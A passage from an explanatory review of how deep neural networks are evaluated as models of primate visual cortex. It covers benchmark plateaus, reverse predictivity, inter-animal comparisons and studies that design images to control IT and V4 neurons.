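| DINOv3 ViT-B | 0.713 | 0.796 | 0.537 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.725 | 0.795 | 0.542 |

On the main Brain-Score images, the three most modern networks score about as well as AlexNet, which dates from 2012. On the newer photographs, they score somewhat better than AlexNet but no better than an ordinary ResNet-152. Neither column shows a sharp drop, but both average over several brain areas, so a drop in IT alone might not show.

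The result also depends on the brain region. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, trained a family of vision transformers while varying the model, the amount of training and the type of image. The larger models became more similar to the human brain, most of all in higher-level regions. In V1, however, Mendki, Srivastava and Soni (2026) found less advantage for modern networks. Their paper, *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity*, used brain scans of eight people and reported that the most modern networks matched V1 no better than HMAX, a hand-designed model from 1999 that scored highest of all the models by RSA.

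The size of the test images can even make a model's similarity to the brain appear to decline with training. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model-Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), similarity to V1 appeared to fall from 0.053 to 0.023 during standard training when the test images were 224 pixels wide. When they were 32 pixels wide, the size used in training, similarity ended where it had started. This experiment concerned V1 and small images, so it doesn't refute the results for IT. But public networks also differ in the image size they were trained on, and a comparison of their neural scores should control for it.

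The fitting method matters at least as much as the network. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rose steadily as they used more recorded responses to fit the mapping from network to brain, and that the amount of data had a larger effect than anything else they varied. Replacing the usual weighted sum with a more flexible mapping shared across subjects raised the score on the newer macaque photographs from 0.801 to 0.846, a gain slightly larger than the difference between AlexNet and DINOv3 in the table. Part of the plateau may therefore be due to a shortage of neural data rather than a limit of the networks.

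The evidence for a plateau is strong, because two groups found it with different models and different recordings. A decline is plausible for macaque IT, where Linsley and colleagues found one in several datasets, but there is too little evidence to call it a general rule. Either finding undermines the expectation that progress in computer vision will automatically produce better models of the brain. Both are compatible with the 2014 result, which concerned much less accurate networks.

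### DiCarlo's position and training on IT recordings

DiCarlo does not appear to have published a direct reply to Linsley and colleagues. His 2023 commentary answered Bowers's team, and the scaling studies came from Schrimpf's laboratory. DiCarlo's collaborators and critics largely agree about how recognition accuracy relates to prediction of IT neurons. Gokce and Schrimpf describe the plateau they found as consistent with the Linsley team's 2023 findings, and Linsley, Feng and Serre thank both Schrimpf and Yamins for helping to edit their 2025 article.

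DiCarlo's group had already begun to train networks for more than accuracy. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, trained networks to recognise objects while also representing images in a way that resembled recordings from macaque IT. The networks that became more similar to IT also made more human-like errors and were harder to fool with adversarial images. The harmonizer works in the opposite direction, using human behaviour to improve the prediction of neurons. The benefits of training on IT recordings carried over to images of a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the neural training data.

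Gokce and colleagues tried a similar approach on a larger scale, alternating between ImageNet photographs and neural recordings during training. The neural score kept rising as they added recordings, and training on one dataset usually improved prediction of the others. But the gains were small. With all the available data, the average score of a small vision transformer rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-S and ResNet-50, benefited little and got worse on some datasets.

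## Stricter tests: predicting models from neurons, and controlling neurons with images

Networks that differ greatly in design, training and accuracy often get similar scores for predicting neural activity. This may be partly because the regression used to make the predictions can give weight to only the few units that resemble neurons. Researchers have therefore devised stricter tests. Some predict the model's units from neurons, and others use a model to design images that should push a neuron's activity to a chosen level.

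### How a flexible fit hides differences

A layer might have 1,000 units, of which 50 respond like IT neurons and 950 respond to things that IT neurons don't respond to. The regression can assign near-zero weights to those 950 units and still predict the neurons well. A second network with only the 50 useful units would get the same score, although it would be much more like IT.

A regression can also make up for poor features by combining many of them. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) limits how many units the regression may use for each neuron. In predicting V1 neurons, a network with random connection strengths came closer to a trained network only when the regression could use hundreds of units.

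Networks also differ in how many independent directions their responses vary along. A common measure is effective dimensionality, where λᵢ is the variance along direction *i*:

effective dimensionality = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If ten directions share the variance equally, the result is 10. If one has 91% of the variance and the other nine have 1% each, it is about 1.2. Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, found that networks with more dimensions tended to be better at predicting responses to new images, both in monkey neurons and in human brain scans. These networks were also better at learning new categories. Many researchers had expected good models of visual cortex to have few dimensions, because a compressed representation ignores irrelevant changes in the image.

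The brain's representation may have many dimensions, in which case these networks really are more like it. But more dimensions also give the regression more features to fit with. Testing on new images rules out simple overfitting, but it doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether the best predictor is the right model in a case where they knew the answer. They used 4.5 million judgments in which people saw three photographs and picked the odd one out:

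1. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 networks so that it reproduced the human judgments as well as possible.
2. They used one of the fitted networks to generate artificial judgments, with as much random variation as people show.
3. They fitted all 20 networks from scratch to the artificial judgments.
4. They checked whether the network that had generated the judgments also predicted them best.

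Avitan and Golan repeated this with each network as the source and with 30 random samples of images. Even with millions of judgments, the source network came first less than 80% of the time. That is far above the 5% expected by chance, so predictive accuracy is informative, but the errors consistently favoured some networks over others. They traced these errors mainly to the transformation, which changes how the network arranges the images relative to one another, and to effective dimensionality.

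The study tested behaviour, so the error rate for neural recordings could be higher or lower. Avitan and Golan chose behaviour partly because realistic neural noise is hard to simulate. Their test was easier than real research in one way, because the right model was always among the candidates.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto developed reverse predictivity, which measures how well recorded neurons predict a model's units. Kar had earlier worked with DiCarlo and co-authored the 2018 Brain-Score paper.

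*Beyond One-Way Mapping* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) describes recordings from 288 sites in the IT cortex of two macaques. The animals viewed 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and faces, and had to tell the objects apart in all 45 pairs. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers also used 300 outlines, drawings and other artistic renderings of the same objects. The full study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026.

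The networks that predicted IT well explained about 50% of the variance in its responses. But they often contained units that the IT neurons could not predict, according to the abstract of *Reverse Predictivity*. When Muzellec and Kar used one monkey's neurons to predict the other's, they found no such asymmetry. They conclude that the networks represent things that IT does not.

The control is important because 288 sites are a tiny sample of IT, so a unit could look unpredictable only because the electrodes missed the neurons that carry its signal. If so, one monkey's neurons should also have trouble predicting the other's. Symmetric prediction between monkeys doesn't rule this out, since two monkeys sampled in the same way could predict each other equally badly. A better test is to compare how well IT neurons predict another monkey's neurons with how well they predict the network's units.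 The samples should also be comparable, because electrodes in two monkeys may pick up similar kinds of neurons, while an analysis of a network can include every unit in a layer.

Muzellec and Kar then separated "common" units, which the neurons predict well, from "unique" units, which they predict badly. In four networks, including AlexNet and a vision transformer, the best-predicted tenth of units was better than the worst-predicted tenth at predicting how accurately people and macaques told objects apart. This suggests that the network uses the unique units for recognition, but that they are a poorer guide to how primates recognize objects.

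In *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*, Muzellec reports that larger capacity and better performance on a single task raised forward predictivity but lowered reverse predictivity, while training on several behaviourally meaningful tasks improved both. Muzellec still considers neural networks the strongest mechanistic hypotheses about the brain. Kar is more critical, and says in York University's announcement that models that fail the reverse test are not really good hypotheses.

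### Raising reverse predictivity by training

In *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) tried to reduce the asymmetry without training on neural data. They trained a ResNet-50 without category labels and added a penalty that controlled how quickly variance falls from the network's strongest direction to its weaker ones. A steeper fall concentrates the variance in fewer directions.

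With the steepest fall, reverse predictivity rose from 12% to 29%. A combined score rose from about 20% to 31%. With *F* for forward and *R* for reverse predictivity, its formula is:

combined score = 2*FR* / (*F* + *R*)

If the formula holds for these averages, forward predictivity fell from at least 44% to about 33%, even allowing for rounding, though Kostousov and colleagues call the loss modest. The network's effective dimensionality also fell, so it had become easier to predict partly because there was less in it to predict. In the extreme case, a network that represented only one property of an image would do very well on the reverse test if IT represented that property too. Reverse predictivity is therefore useful only together with forward predictivity and a measure of recognition.

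Brain-Score's maintainers added the measure to the platform's code on 2 March 2026 by merging S4b1n3's *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (2026), which Muzellec submitted under that username. The benchmark uses the older Majaj recordings. Its ceiling of 0.88 allows for noise in the neurons, which are now the predictors. AlexNet scored about 0.10 in a trial run. The merge makes the test available but doesn't by itself determine how much it counts in the ranking.

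### Other brains as the standard

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* proposes a more general version of the monkey-to-monkey control, in which a model should pass only if its behaviour and internal responses differ from a brain's by no more than one brain differs from another. Models already nearly meet this standard on some familiar tests. For example, they predict the Majaj IT recordings about 90% as well as another monkey's neurons do. The proposal allows any measure of similarity, so the test can still be too easy if the measure is lenient.

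The paper also disputes Malhotra and Bowers's conclusion from swapped backgrounds, because IT itself represents properties unrelated to an object's category. Researchers are still studying how much brains differ. Kar and DiCarlo (2025), in *Inter-individual Variability in Primate Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations*, compared the responses of eight macaques to 640 images to measure how similar one monkey's IT is to another's.

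*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) addresses the leniency of the measure by looking for the strictest kind of mapping that still works between animals, and using it to map models to brains and brains to models. Matching each unit to exactly one neuron would be very strict, perhaps too strict even for two animals of the same species.

In *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026), Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues added a requirement about how brain regions relate to one another. One of the paper's two senior authors, Matthias Bethge, co-signed DiCarlo's 2023 reply to Bowers. The team tested 47 image and video networks against brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second videos.

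Suppose that one person's V1 predicts another person's V1 with a score of 0.6, V2 with 0.5 and a face-selective region with 0.1. A network layer scores 0.6 on V1, 0.5 on V2 and 0.5 on the face region. On an ordinary V1 benchmark, the layer would score as highly as a human V1. But it predicts the face region much better than a human V1 does, so its pattern of scores is wrong. To detect such mismatches, Höfling and colleagues calculate the pattern across all regions and correlate the network's pattern with the brain's.

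On the ordinary measures, several very different networks scored about as well as the top-ranked family, V-JEPA 2, which learns from video without labels. With regression, the best networks matched or exceeded the scores for one human brain compared with another. The patterns across regions were very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. Networks with equivalent scores for a region also differed sharply on this test.

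A network could fail the test even if its visual features were right. People's brains may share responses that are not purely visual, such as shifts of attention during a video, and a network that only processes the images would miss these. Höfling and colleagues accept that ordinary scores may be enough for a model used as a tool to predict neurons' responses, but they argue that claims about shared computations need stronger evidence.

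### Controlling neurons with images

DiCarlo's group got its best evidence for the models by using them to control neurons. In 2019 Pouya Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a network to design images to strongly activate chosen neurons in V4. The images drove V4 sites beyond the activity that natural images normally produce. MIT News called this the most rigorous test yet of such models. The synthetic images looked quite unlike the photographs researchers usually use to test the models' predictions, so the result could not depend only on similarity between the two sets.

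Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, extended the method to IT, with DiCarlo as senior author. Each experiment took two days:

1. On the first day, the team recorded the responses of about ten IT sites to natural photographs.
2. Overnight, they fitted the network's IT layer to those sites by regression.
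3. They used the fitted network to find small pixel changes to new photographs that should raise the activity of one site, or a chosen combination of sites, and leave the rest of the activity alone.
4. On the second day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs and compared its responses.

The changes to the photographs were nearly invisible to people. The team measured the effects on neural activity in σ, a unit based on the normal range of a site's responses. In three examples with single target sites, activity at the target rose by an average of 5.4σ, 3.8σ and 3.5σ across 50 photographs. The first target site had fired at 54 to 294 spikes per second for the original photographs, and averaged 514 for the altered ones. Activity at non-target sites changed little.

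For combinations of sites, the intended change averaged 2.7σ, about two and a half times the unintended change for a typical photograph. The network correctly predicted which combinations would be easier to activate, but it overestimated the effects, predicting averages between about 4σ and 10σ in simulations. Preliminary tests suggested that lowering a site's activity was harder than raising it.

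### Equal predictors, unequal control

*Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), published in October by a team at Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes models that predict neurons' responses about equally well but differ in how well they control those responses. For each neuron, a model generates images meant to produce 11 different firing rates, some far outside the neuron's normal range. The model has to get the intermediate rates right as well as the maximum.

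In an earlier paper from the same project, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (2025), Prince, Wang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. They fitted both to neurons in the face patches of two macaques, using 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs similarly well.

The team chose the five most reliable recording sites and altered ten photographs in 11 steps for each site. They then correlated the intended activity with the recorded activity:

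| Network | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.470 | 0.308 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.855 | 0.711 |

The adversarially trained network seemed to change the contours of faces, while the standard one changed local textures such as hair and fur. Prince and colleagues also made "controversial" images, for which one network predicted high activity and the other low activity. Only the adversarially trained network's predictions correlated positively with the recordings. The method is spreading, and Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces a review by Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte on designing images for which rival models make different predictions.

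Five sites per monkey is a small sample, but the project has since grown. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) tested ten networks on neurons from V3, V4 and IT in five macaques. All except AlexNet had similar prediction scores, and the adversarially trained networks were consistently good at controlling the neurons. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) describes a similar difference between adversarially trained and standard models that predict human brain scans equally well.

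*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Some features, especially fine detail, vary very little across natural images, so the regression can give them badly wrong weights without losing much accuracy. But when software alters an image to raise the predicted response, it makes large changes to whichever features have large weights, even if those weights are wrong.

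A simple case shows how big the gap can be. Let *x* be a feature with a standard deviation of 1 across natural images, and *y* an independent feature with a standard deviation of 0.01. The neuron responds only to *x*, but the regression has given *y* a large weight by mistake:

neuron's response = *x*

model's prediction = *x* + 5*y*

On natural images, the correlation between the two is 0.999. To raise the prediction by 1 with the smallest possible change, the software adds 1/26 to *x* and 5/26 to *y*. The neuron's response therefore rises by only 1/26, or about 4% of what the model predicted.

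The theory also accounts for the more surprising finding that some networks could predict which images from other networks would work, even though they couldn't control neurons themselves. In the example, the model has the right weight for *x*, so it would correctly predict the effect of an image in which only *x* had changed.

### What control reveals about mechanism

Successful control partly answers the argument about confounds, because the experimenter changes the image deliberately. If a model relied on fur to predict the activity of a neuron selective for a cat's shape, images altered using that model would have more fur, and the neuron would not respond. When altered images change a neuron's activity as predicted, the network must have captured something about what drives that neuron. Gaziv and colleagues demonstrated such control for new photographs, and Prince and colleagues showed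 that ordinary prediction scores do not guarantee it.

Control is also a limited test of the whole network, because the experimenter uses the fitted combination of units. An experimenter could use a network to control IT well even if many of its other units had no counterpart in IT. Reverse predictivity can detect such units. The overestimated effects suggest that the fitted combination, too, is only partly right.

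Prediction and control both test how a neuron's response depends on the image, but not the steps that lead to the response, such as feedback between areas. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that explaining a mechanism requires measuring and manipulating its component processes. For vision, this could mean silencing or stimulating an intermediate area, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether later stages change in the same way.

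*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) takes a step in this direction by electrically stimulating high-level visual cortex instead of changing the image. The method combines a model of how electrical current changes nearby activity with a network whose units are laid out like cortex. It then matches the best stimulation sites in the network to sites in the monkey's brain. In two macaques performing a recognition task, stimulation chosen this way significantly changed what the animals appeared to perceive. This supports the model's account of how activity in high-level cortex affects behaviour, a link that image-based control of neurons does not test. Showing that the network's particular features matter would require comparing it, in the same experiment, with rival networks that use the same layout and model of the current.
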